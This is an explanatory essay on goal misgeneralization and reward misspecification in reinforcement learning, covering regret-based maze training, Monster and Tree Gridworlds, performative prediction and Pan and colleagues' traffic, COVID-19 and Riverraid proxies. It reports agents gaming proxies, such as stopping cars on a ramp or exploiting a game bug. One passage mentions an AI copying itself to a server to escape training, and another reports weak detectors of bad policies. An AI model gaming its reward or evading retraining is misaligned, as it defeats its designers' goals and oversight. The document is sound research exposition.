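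Under Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the minimum on this objective is also within ε of the best intended return in deployment. The proof takes three steps:

1. The deployment distribution is one of the distributions the adversary could have picked, so regret in deployment is no higher than the worst-case regret.
2. The policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable.
3. The lowest achievable is zero, because a policy that sees the level can do the best thing in each one.

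So regret in deployment is at most ε. With ε = 0.02, the mouse loses at most 0.02, whereas the policy in Theorem 1 lost more than 0.72. The bound doesn't depend on α or β. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in some level, and the adversary can put all the probability on that level, however rare it was in ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of optimal under every possible distribution of levels must be approximately minimax in this sense.

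The guarantee weakens gradually as the adversary gets worse at finding high-regret levels. If the levels it picks always have regret within 0.05 of the maximum, the bound rises from 0.02 to 0.07.

Hidden information can cause a bigger problem. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two doors, the mouse can't see which, and opening the wrong door ends the run. Choosing at random gives an expected regret of 0.5, and no policy has a lower worst case. A mouse that also ignores visible cheese half the time has an expected regret of 0.5 in mazes where the cheese is visible. Its worst case is no higher, so the objective doesn't favour a mouse that always goes to visible cheese. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes how this affects training. Once the agent's regret is no higher than this bound on any level, the adversary keeps picking levels where regret can't fall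 further, and learning stagnates even if other levels leave room for improvement. The paper proposes a refined objective to deal with this.

Minimizing worst-case regret also works better than the simpler approach of maximizing worst-case return. An adversary that selects for low returns can pick mazes where walls seal off the cheese. Every policy scores zero in these mazes, so the mouse learns nothing. Regret is also zero, so an adversary that selects for high regret does not favor them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained with a low-return adversary in the corner maze, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable under most training mixes, compared with around 18% of ordinary levels. The resulting agents did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

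### Mice, dishes and keys

The experiments use three tasks on a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, the proxy goal is to reach the dish, and touching either one ends the run. Keys and Chests adapts the game in which agents hoarded keys. Its ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while levels with 10 keys and 3 chests mostly distinguish opening chests from collecting keys.

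Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested each agent on levels from the distinguishing generator alone. They compared three ways of training:

- Domain randomization draws fresh levels from a fixed mix and maximizes the average return.
- Prioritized level replay draws levels from the same mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores the levels with the highest regret for further training.
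- ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of the stored levels. In the main experiments, the alterations could move walls or the mouse's starting position but never moved the cheese relative to the corner or the dish.

The second and third methods need an estimate of regret, and each was run with two different estimators. One subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the best return it has ever achieved there. The other uses a search algorithm to compute the true best return, which is feasible only because the mazes are small. For Keys and Chests, the search tries 21,600 possible orders of collection in each level.

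| Task | Fixed mix of levels | Training on high-regret levels |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Pursues the proxy until about 10% of levels are distinguishing | Every version reliable at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reliable from about 1% | Reliable at lower shares than the fixed mix |
| Keys and Chests | Pursues the proxy until about 10% | ACCEL with exact regret reliable at every share above zero; ACCEL with estimated regret worse than the fixed mix |

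The agents that failed were still capable. Those trained on a fixed mix did well in ordinary levels and earned a high proxy return in the distinguishing ones. ACCEL with exact regret did best overall, and in all three tasks it remained robust even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When the adversary finds one such level, it can store that level and fill the collection with near copies.

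The thresholds for the fixed mix range from 1% to 10%, and 2% was enough in CoinRun, so no share seems safe in general. How the maze is represented to the mouse also matters. In Cheese on a Dish, the observation shows the dish's position in six layers and the cheese's position in only one. The experimenters did this to make the dish easier to learn. With one layer for each, all the methods were fairly robust, even at small shares. The extra layers made the fixed mix much more likely to fail, although the levels and the reward were the same.

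Longer training gave a rough test of the role of ε, since it should bring the agent closer to the best return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended the runs in Cheese on a Dish. With one distinguishing level in a thousand, agents trained on a fixed mix gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued past the usual 200 million steps, as one would expect from Theorem 1. When distinguishing levels were rarer, longer training helped less. Even 1,500 million steps did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based methods took only about twice as long per run in the two cheese tasks (80 minutes instead of 40 on one graphics processor), so they still needed much less computing time to get rid of the proxy goal.

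Nobody measured ε in these runs, so they support the theorem only qualitatively. An agent could also have become more reliable with longer training for reasons largely unrelated to its distance from the optimum.

### Where regret-based training still failed

Theorem 2 guarantees robustness whatever the share of distinguishing levels, but the methods in the experiments had limits that the theorem's adversary doesn't. When distinguishing levels were very rare, prioritized replay had few to store, and its agents pursued the proxy. When there were none, neither replay nor the main version of ACCEL could produce any. Other agents were reliable for most cheese positions but had "blind spots", which the experimenters found by moving the cheese through 122 positions in a fixed maze.

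The failure in Keys and Chests is more worrying, because the more flexible adversary did worse. The best possible return in a level is usually unknown, so in practice regret is estimated from the best return the agent has achieved there. Suppose the best possible return is 0.9 but a mouse that pursues the proxy has never scored above 0. Its true regret is 0.9, but its estimated regret is 0 − 0 = 0, so the level looks useless for training. The distinguishing levels of Keys and Chests have only three chests, so the agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance. ACCEL used these biased estimates to choose levels and so concentrated on the wrong ones.

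An agent that consistently pursues the proxy may rarely produce evidence that a better result was possible, so the regret estimate could be least accurate when it is most needed to detect a wrong goal. The problem extends beyond small mazes. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy. *TRACED* (2025) describes two common substitutes, one based on the highest return observed so far and one on how far results exceeded the agent's own predictions. Both would be low if the mouse never finds the cheese and has learned to expect no reward in such mazes.

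Another approach, used in *Dreaming in Code*, is to prioritize levels that the agent solves only some of the time. This doesn't require knowing the best return. But a mouse that always goes to the corner fails most distinguishing levels every time, so this approach might pass over them too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied the method as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

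Even with good regret estimates, the usual guarantee for regret-based training holds only if training converges. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the agent can solve every solvable level if it and the level generator reach an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, and if the environment's rewards meet certain conditions. The maze experiments suggest that current methods often stop short of equilibrium.

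Abdel Sadek and colleagues are hopeful that the approach will improve as systems become more capable, since more capable systems should be better at finding or constructing levels where an agent has high regret. That seems plausible if the adversary can judge regret accurately. The Keys and Chests result shows what can happen when the adversary judges regret inaccurately.

### Generating the right levels and scoring them correctly

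Both theorems assume that the space of levels is known and that the agent can train in any level. They don't require the designer to know the proxy goal or which levels would expose it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing how ACCEL could alter levels. When it could move the cheese freely, training succeeded even though the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. When its alterations could put the cheese away from the corner only as often as the original mix did, ACCEL did worse than the main version, because most altered copies of a rare level turned back into ordinary levels.

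The success with free alterations depended on the designers' decision to let alterations move the cheese. That choice is natural in a maze, but it is harder to make when nobody can list how deployment might differ from training. If the simulator always put the cheese in the corner, even an adversary with perfect regret estimates would find nothing wrong.

Partial coverage can still help. In one experiment, the distinguishing training levels placed the cheese only within a square around the corner, while the test levels placed it anywhere. Agents trained on a fixed mix did badly for every size of square. Regret-based training amplified the restricted levels and in some cases produced agents that fetched the cheese from anywhere. Neither theorem guarantees this for levels outside the training space.

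The theorems also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, where the proxy and the intended goal differ. The maze experiments can't test this assumption because a line of code checks whether the mouse has reached the cheese. Rewards learned from human input are less reliable. *GIFT* (2026), on adapting robots to human objectives, notes that a learned reward may give arbitrary or misleading values to states its training data did not cover. Those states are likely to include the distinguishing levels, which are rare by assumption.

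Suppose the learned reward mistakenly gives 1 for reaching the corner and 0 for reaching the cheese whenever the two are apart. Under that reward, a mouse that goes to the corner has no regret and one that fetches the cheese has the maximum. The adversary would seek out the levels where the reward is wrong and train the mouse to stop fetching the cheese. Theorem 2 would still hold, but it would guarantee good performance under the faulty reward, so a smaller ε would make the problem worse.

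It would therefore be sensible to use the adversary to find doubtful levels and have people check the reward there before training on them. For future work, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a related approach, which is to treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels during training and look for behaviour that is safe despite the uncertainty.

### Agents that change their own situation

In this model, an agent never influences which level it gets. The level comes from a fixed distribution, or from the adversary during training, and stays the same for the whole run, so the shift is exogenous by construction. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses a broader version of the framework in which the environment's free parameters may vary at each step, but the agent's actions need not cause that variation.

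The omission matters when one run affects the next. Suppose two routes to the cheese are equally short, but taking one of them knocks over a wall and makes tomorrow's maze almost unsolvable. A mouse that takes this route every day has zero regret in each maze, because regret compares its return with the best return achievable in that maze. The mouse meets the standard of Theorem 2 but still gets a much lower return over a week than a mouse that leaves the wall standing. Treating the whole week as one long level would include the damage in regret, but the adversary would have to simulate whole weeks, and the designer would have to realize in advance that the days are connected.

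The model also treats the policy as finished, because whether a level is distinguishing depends on the best policies for the proxy, which may be far beyond the agent's current ability. The two-room example is a distinguishing level because a flawless pursuer of the proxy goes to the empty room B. Yet the agent with the 30% error rate took the coin, so the correct reward gave it no reason to abandon the proxy. Here α is 1, its maximum, and training at that skill still leaves the proxy in place. If the agent kept training with the correct reward as it improved, it would try room B, earn nothing and learn to stay away. If its skill improved only after training had ended, it would keep going to room B because no further training would correct it.

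## Monster and Tree Gridworld: the agent's own success creates the new states

In the maze experiments, the agent had no influence on where the cheese was. Shah and colleagues built two small games, both with correct rewards, in which the agent itself brings about the situation that exposes its goal. This happens after training in Monster Gridworld and while the agent is still learning in Tree Gridworld.

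### Shields after the last monster

Monster Gridworld is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Collecting an apple gives a reward of 1. The monsters chase the agent, and a collision gives a reward of -1 unless the agent is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Picking up a shield gives no reward. The agent sees the whole grid and the number of shields it is carrying, which can't exceed ten. The best policy concentrates on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

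Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, for at least 3 billion steps each. For each episode length, they trained ten agents with different random seeds, dropped the best and worst, and ran each of the other eight for 100 episodes of 200 steps. The agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random.

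Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in short episodes, as does one that prefers them only while it needs them. The short episodes did contain evidence for the intended goal, because the agents ate some apples and earned reward for them, but never for shields. This evidence shifted the 25-step agents part of the way towards apples once the monsters were gone, but Shah and colleagues' videos show them still picking up many shields they didn't need.

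In a discussion of the companion post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, one of the team recalled that they knew from the start which mechanism they wanted to show and adjusted the game quite a bit to get it. At first the agents ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster, with a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of failure can happen, but it is little evidence of how often to expect it, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge about many of their examples.

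### Is a longer episode a change in the environment?

Shah and colleagues call the shift agent-induced and describe it as "induced solely by running the agent longer", although the experimenters lengthened the episodes, which looks like an exogenous shift. If the step count is part of the state, lengthening the episodes even changed the dynamics, because a run that used to end after step 25 now continues.

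The classification seems right, because extra time doesn't remove any monsters. Destroying a monster uses up a shield, so the agent must collect and use five shields to clear the grid. An agent too unskilled to collect more than four in 200 steps never sees a grid without monsters, so shields stay useful to it until the end. It could have exactly the same preference for shields as a more capable agent without anyone finding out.

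How long an agent spends without monsters depends on its speed and the episode length. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to clear the grid of monsters. It would have no monster-free steps in a 25-step episode, 60 in a 100-step episode and 160 in a 200-step one. If it took only 15 steps, it would have 10 monster-free steps in every 25-step episode and would learn from the reward to switch to apples. The proxy therefore persists through training and fails later only if the agent is too slow to clear the grid during training episodes but fast enough to clear it afterwards.

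As in the earlier locked-door case, two changes combine to cause the loss. Two further experiments would help confirm this. The first would run an early, clumsy version of the 25-step agent for 200 steps, which should leave it with monsters most of the time. The second would make the monsters return after each collision, which would keep shields useful in long episodes. Shah and colleagues ran a random agent for comparison, but a random agent doesn't pursue shields or apples.

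A tester could also have found the problem without a long run by starting the trained agent in a grid with no monsters. This exogenous shift would produce the same kind of state. But the tester would have to think of trying it, whereas the agent gets there on its own if the run is long enough.

### Ten trees and how they grow back

The team first tried to build a version of the monster game for an agent that never stops learning. According to the same recollection, they found no algorithm that worked, and the agents typically didn't even learn to collect shields. They then simplified the game until it contained only trees.

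Tree Gridworld is a 10-by-10 grid with ten trees. Chopping a tree earns 1 and removes it. If n trees are left, and n is less than ten, the chance that a new one appears at a random empty place in the next step is

r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + 10))

In the main experiment, r_max is 0.3 and r_min is one in a million.

| Trees left | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait for a new tree |
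|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.29 | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.22 | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 0.09 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

In the long run, the agent can't chop more trees than grow. It can harvest up to 0.29 trees per step if it keeps nine standing and 0.22 if it keeps five, so moderate overcutting doesn't reduce the harvest very much. But if the agent chops the last tree, it earns 1 and then waits a million steps on average for the next tree to appear. An agent that had kept a single tree standing could have harvested up to about 87,000 trees in that time.

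Whether this makes it worth sparing the last tree depends on the discount factor. If we ignore walking time, always leaving the last tree beats chopping it when the discount factor is above about 0.92. Below that, a learner would have no reason to spare the tree, even if it knew the formula perfectly.

There are no episodes or resets, and no separate test phase. For efficiency, the agent runs in 256 copies of the grid at once, all using the same policy. Each copy fetches the latest version of the policy every 128 steps.

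### From random play to deforestation and back

To follow the policy as it changed, Shah and colleagues measured its "affinity" for trees:

affinity = (policy's return − random policy's return) / (greedy policy's return − random policy's return)

An affinity of 0 means that the agent chops about as many trees as it would by moving at random, and 1 means that it chops as greedily as it can. Affinity was measured separately for each number of trees from one to ten, in 200-step tests where every chopped tree came back at once to keep the number constant. The measure is approximate because the tests place trees at random, while in the real run the trees still standing tend to be the ones farthest from the agent.

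At the start, the agent moves at random and rarely chops anything, so there are usually ten trees. As it learns to chop, its reward rises and the number of trees falls. Near the peak of its reward, it still goes for trees when only one, two or three are left, and most of the 256 grids soon have none. A long period of almost no reward follows. Eventually the agent's affinity in grids with one to three trees drops to near zero, and both the trees and the reward recover. By the end, it leaves trees alone when there are six or fewer and chops readily when there are seven or more. The grids then usually hold between six and nine trees. Shah and colleagues picked this run at random and saw the same pattern with other seeds.

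Up to the peak, better chopping had always brought more reward. The agent had not yet been skilled enough to make trees scarce, so its experience was equally consistent with "chop trees sustainably" and "chop trees as fast as possible". It became good at chopping before it had any evidence about what happens when the trees run out.

The number of copies probably helped the agent recover. In a single bare grid, a tree would appear about once every million steps, but across 256 bare grids, one would appear about every 3,900 steps. Since the copies share a policy, what the agent learned from that tree would help in every other copy.

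The agent's behaviour doesn't show whether it had the wrong goal, or had the right one, reward over the long run, and didn't know how slowly a thin forest grows back. The effect on the trees is the same either way. Shah and colleagues say that the run can be viewed as goal misgeneralization, and they list "chopping trees at a given speed" among the agent's capabilities, so on their account it could have chopped more slowly.

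In other runs, Shah and colleagues set r_min to zero. The agent again cut down every tree, and this time it never recovered.

No code was released for the tree gridworld. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024), a student project, rebuilt it from the published description and trained an agent for about 100,000 steps, but did not try to reproduce the deforestation.

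### When learning repairs the damage

In CoinRun, the designers had to add levels with a moved coin. The tree agent produced equivalent situations itself, so nobody had to foresee that the trees might run out. In the maze theorems, α is the share of training situations that distinguish the two goals. For the tree agent, α starts near zero and rises as the agent improves.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes a general argument of this kind in *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Then it is enough to have a good objective and keep retraining on whatever comes up. When the inputs change, the system does badly for a while and adapts, and the total cost of adapting is small. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, assuming that the system behaves well ever after. Let k be the number of decisions the system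 makes before retraining catches up. Over T decisions, the goal is to lose no more, compared with an aligned system, than a constant times

ρ × k × √T

If ρ, k and the constant are all 1, the bound is 100 for ten thousand decisions, or 0.01 per decision, and 1,000 for a million, or 0.001 per decision. Standard theory proves a bound like this when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped). Neural networks don't meet that condition, and Christiano's case for expecting something similar from them is informal.

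The tree game shows how much the bound depends on ρ. With r_min at one in a million, an agent that chops the last tree in a grid can lose up to about 290,000 trees, even if it acts perfectly afterwards. In a long enough run, that finite loss hardly matters. With r_min at zero, the agent loses every tree the grid would have produced. ρ then grows with the length of the run, and the bound grows faster than the total harvest, so it provides no useful guarantee.

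The delay k also matters, because each copy of the grid can be using a policy up to 128 steps out of date. If the agent clears the last few trees within that time, an update based on other copies comes too late to change what it does in that one.

A correct reward can't fix an agent that has stopped learning, as the agent with the misleading partner showed. More training on long episodes would very likely have fixed the 25-step agents in Monster Gridworld, given how the 100-step agents behaved.

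However, continued learning makes testing harder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that evaluators test a fixed version of a model, so their results hold only until the next update. For example, an evaluator who tested the tree agent just before the forests disappeared would have found it getting more reward than ever.

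An agent's own actions can also end its learning. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes an AI system that copies itself to another server, where training no longer changes it. The post argues that continual learning doesn't remove the underlying problem, because every new action tests a policy trained on everything that came before.

Learning also can't repair the damage if nobody notices it. Christiano allows that a world could be dangerous even if every decision in it is low-stakes. Things might get worse in thousands of small steps, none of which people understand well enough to score correctly. There would then be plenty of new data but no feedback favouring the intended goal.

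### When the damage is permanent

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes irreversible damage as entering a part of the environment with no path back to high reward. Its example is a robot arm that pushes an object out of reach. The bare grid with no regrowth is such a place. The reward there is accurate, but every action earns zero, so the agent can't learn from the reward that it should have left a tree standing. *Leave no Trace* (2017) notes that an agent in an irreversible state stays stuck and learns nothing.

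It can be hard for the agent to recognise such a state. In practice, *Leave no Trace* counts a state as irreversible after the agent has tried and failed N times to get back to safety. With a higher N, people step in less often, but the agent wastes more time when it is stuck. In the tree game, this rule would class a bare grid as irreversible for almost any reasonable N, even when r_min is one in a million. A person would then replant the trees long before one grew back.

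Shah and colleagues tried only two values of r_min. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) makes reversibility adjustable in eight simulated manipulation tasks. Agents trained without resets do much worse when more of the states are irreversible, and many get permanently stuck. Comparisons with reversible tasks of the same geometry indicate that irreversibility, rather than task difficulty, causes these failures.

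Another option is to let the agent ask for advice before it does something it can't undo. Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees rely on trying every kind of behaviour, so an agent using one might cut down the last tree before learning that it shouldn't. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) discusses this problem and proves that in general any algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for ever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent could learn under ordinary conditions, the agent's performance approaches the mentor's and it needs to ask less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to Markov decision processes with irreversible dynamics, on the assumption that the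 agent can transfer what it learns between similar states. A mentor could have helped the tree agent only if it had asked before cutting down the last tree.

### When changing the world raises the score

The tree agent changed its behavior because its reward collapsed once it had ruined the forest. In other systems, the score rises when the surroundings change, so further training makes the change larger.

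*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* considers a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience until they are easier to predict. Such shifts aren't always bad. A collision warning that works well also changes its own data, since it leaves fewer crashes to predict. The recommender's case is a problem because its designers wanted better predictions, but both methods raise the score.

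Whether a system finds the second method can depend on how it learns. In one test, a program guesses two random numbers each round, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for the current round is zero for each. But if the program guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. If that number has a variance of 1, guessing just above 0.5 raises its expected squared error from 1 to about 1.25 but removes all uncertainty about the other number in the next round.

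Programs trained with ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts each guess to reduce the error in the current round, almost never learned to guess high. The experimenters then added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Programs that happened to guess high had easier rounds afterwards, so the procedure copied them. With large populations, the programs often learned to guess high, although the task and the measure of success had not changed.

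In a simulated version of the recommender, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but the mix of users and their interests also shifted faster. This extra shift appeared only in learners above 60% accuracy. Below that level, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training, so a designer who tested it only on weak recommenders would have concluded that it was the safer choice. Some shift occurs in the simulation whatever the recommender does, so the finding concerns how much the training method adds.

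The experimenters also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that the next learner placed in a copy benefited from the previous one's influence there. This worked in the guessing game but not in the recommender.

### Training on the effects of the last model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical account of predictions that affect their own outcomes. A bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it. The usual response to shifting data is to retrain:

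next θ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(current θ)

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same loop, in which a deployed model influences its environment and so produces the data for the next model.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two possible goals for this process. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it produces. In their example of a biased coin, a feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + bX + sθX, where b is the coin's own bias and s is the strength of the prediction's influence.

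Retraining sets the next θ to b + sθ. If b and s are both 0.2 and θ starts at 0, it goes to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at b / (1 − s) = 0.25. When X is +1, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which matches how often heads comes up. But the optimal value of θ is b / (1 − 2s), or about 0.33. That model predicts an 83% chance of heads when the true frequency is 77%, yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable.

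A procedure that only fits the latest data produces the accurate forecast, while one that accounts for its own influence produces the exaggerated one. Gradient descent and population-based training differed in much the same way in the guessing game. If the designer wants accurate forecasts, squared error is a proxy, and a more powerful optimizer does worse at the intended goal.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, relative to how sharply the loss curves. Otherwise, retraining can alternate forever between two opposite models, even though there is a stable one between them. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of gradual learners converges to stability however the data respond to the model, as long as the learner's total regret grows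 more slowly than the number of rounds.

Stability is a weak standard, though, since it requires only that retraining change nothing. On a bare grid where trees never grow back, every policy earns zero, so retraining gives no reason to replace the policy that cut them all down. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that using the same model twice produces the same data both times. The tree game violates this assumption because the greedy policy finds ten trees the first time and none the second.

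## The traffic controller that stops merging cars: a stronger policy breaks the correlation

A misspecified reward, unlike the correct reward in the tree game, can keep rising while the intended return falls. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in simulations of more realistic tasks in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards, then scored them on the rewards the designer wanted.

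### Nine proxies in four simulators

The simulators model road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of flaw:

- Misweighting: the proxy includes everything the designer cares about, but in the wrong proportions.
- Ontological misspecification: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
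- Wrong scope: the proxy covers too small an area or period, such as the speed of cars near a merge instead of on the whole road.

They measured capability mainly by network size, changing the width and depth of the agents' networks so that the number of parameters varied by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the simulator. The simulator's rules stayed the same, so any shift came from the policy. As networks grew, the intended return fell for five of the nine proxies, abruptly for four of them.

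| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Intended return as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Abrupt fall |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No fall |
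| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Ontological | Abrupt fall |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No fall |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Fall, but not abrupt |

Only one of the four misweighted proxies lowered the intended return, compared with three of the four ontological ones. That seems reasonable, since a misweighted proxy still rewards each thing the designer wants to some degree. But Pan and colleagues constructed the proxies themselves, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often ordinary reward design goes wrong.

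### A car that never merges

In one traffic simulation, cars from a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars, while a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed.

Agents with smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and kept them there. The highway cars greatly outnumbered the ramp cars and no longer had to slow down for them, so the average speed rose. The average commute became much longer because the people in the stopped cars never arrived.

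Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with 3 kilometres to go. If the car merges, all eleven drive at 25 metres per second and arrive after two minutes. If it stays on the ramp, the other ten drive at 30 metres per second and arrive after 100 seconds, and the average speed of all eleven while they drive is about 27.3 metres per second. After an hour, the eleventh car is still waiting, and the average commuting time has reached about seven minutes. A stopped car can lower the average speed only by a limited amount, because its speed can't go below zero, but its commuting time grows for as long as it waits.

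Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition, a capability threshold at which an agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and the intended return drops sharply. The two-room example had a similar threshold, but its proxy return rose without a jump, whereas the proxy return in these simulations rose rapidly.

The agents of different network sizes were trained separately, so "abrupt" describes the difference between agents of similar size, not a change during one agent's training. Why stopping a car should require a large network is also unclear. Braking is not difficult, so size probably matters because it affects which policies training finds, rather than which ones the network could represent.

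Every day, the COVID-19 agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of social-distancing rules, which ranges over five stages. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. When the proxy left out political cost, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than those with smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which is good for health and the economy. But the intended return fell because strict rules are unpopular when people see few signs of infection.

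Because the thresholds came with little warning, Pan and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on extrapolating from weaker agents. They also tested whether simple detectors could spot a bad policy without access to the intended reward. Each detector compared an unknown policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy, taken from a small or medium-sized network, in the states the unknown policy reached. A detector's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

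On the average-speed proxy, two detectors that averaged the differences over a run scored 53% and 55%, while one that used the range of the differences scored 71%. On the COVID-19 proxy, the same three scored 45%, 60% and 88%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. Nobody would know in advance which detector to trust for a new task.

### Proxies that stayed harmless

Greater capability did not always reduce the intended reward. In one Riverraid task, the intended reward was the game's ordinary score, while the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible and shooting as little as possible. Even though the proxy discouraged shooting in a shooting game, agents with larger networks typically did better on both rewards, because they steered better, survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints.

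Even here, some agents found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game clock keeps running. A halted plane survives without shooting, so it earns a high proxy reward. Some agents can therefore exploit a proxy even when it looks harmless in the overall trend across network sizes.

The other Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. With longer training, the proxy and intended returns rose together at first, but then the proxy return kept rising while the intended return fell. Larger networks did not lower the intended return, so a test that varied only network size would not have revealed the problem.

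In the glucose case, the choice of intended goal depends on whose interests the designer has in mind. The proxy was the patient's health risk and the intended reward was the cost of treatment, which might matter most to a patient who struggles to pay. Agents with larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units. The extra insulin still cost more than the emergencies it prevented. But many people would prefer the larger network's treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues make health the intended reward and cost the proxy in their version of the task.

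### Finer actions and better sensing

Pan and colleagues also varied how precisely an agent could act and how much it could observe. In a traffic simulation, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of some step size. Agents with finer steps earned about the same proxy reward as those with coarser steps, but less intended reward. In the COVID-19 simulation, they increased the rate of random testing, which gave the agent better information about the epidemic. The proxy return showed no clear trend, and the intended return tended to fall slightly.

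These two measures blur the line between the kinds of shift because they alter the connection between the agent and its environment. Rounding happens after the policy chooses an action, and Wibowo and colleagues count noise added at that point as part of the dynamics. The testing rate affects what the agent observes, and Pan and colleagues list it among the parameters of the simulated infection dynamics. If a city tests more people, the change comes from outside the agent, even though it makes the agent more capable.

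However, each agent trained with the same precision or testing rate used in its evaluation. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which faced an unfamiliar coin position, none of them faced an unfamiliar interface after training. The results therefore compare policies that developed under slightly different conditions. Varying network size or training time provides clearer evidence of a policy-induced shift because it changes nothing outside the agent.

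### One proxy, two opposite correlations

Pan and colleagues checked whether the harmful proxies were simply bad from the start. They took a policy from the first 1% of training and the policy with the highest proxy reward, ran each 30 times, and measured the correlation between its proxy and intended returns. The correlation was lower for the trained policy but usually still high. Of the cases they tested, only the average-speed proxy in the merging simulation had a negative correlation.

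The proxy and intended rewards can be highly correlated across runs of the same policy even when changing policies causes a large loss in intended return. Under either a cautious or a relaxed COVID-19 policy, runs with fewer infections could score better on both rewards. Switching from the relaxed policy to the cautious one could still lower the intended return because of the political cost.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that average speed was positively correlated with the intended reward in the same kind of merging simulation. They judged the proxy under ordinary behaviour, using a base policy that imitated a standard model of human driving. When people drive normally, high average speed goes with short commutes because both are signs of free-flowing traffic.

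The two findings are compatible. Pan and colleagues compared whole runs by agents learning to maximise average speed, while Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual states and actions under human-like driving. Human drivers almost never stop permanently on a ramp, so their behaviour contains almost none of the cases that would reverse the correlation. The negative correlation early in training is harder to explain, but an unskilled agent may often hesitate on the ramp, which would help the highway cars and delay its own.

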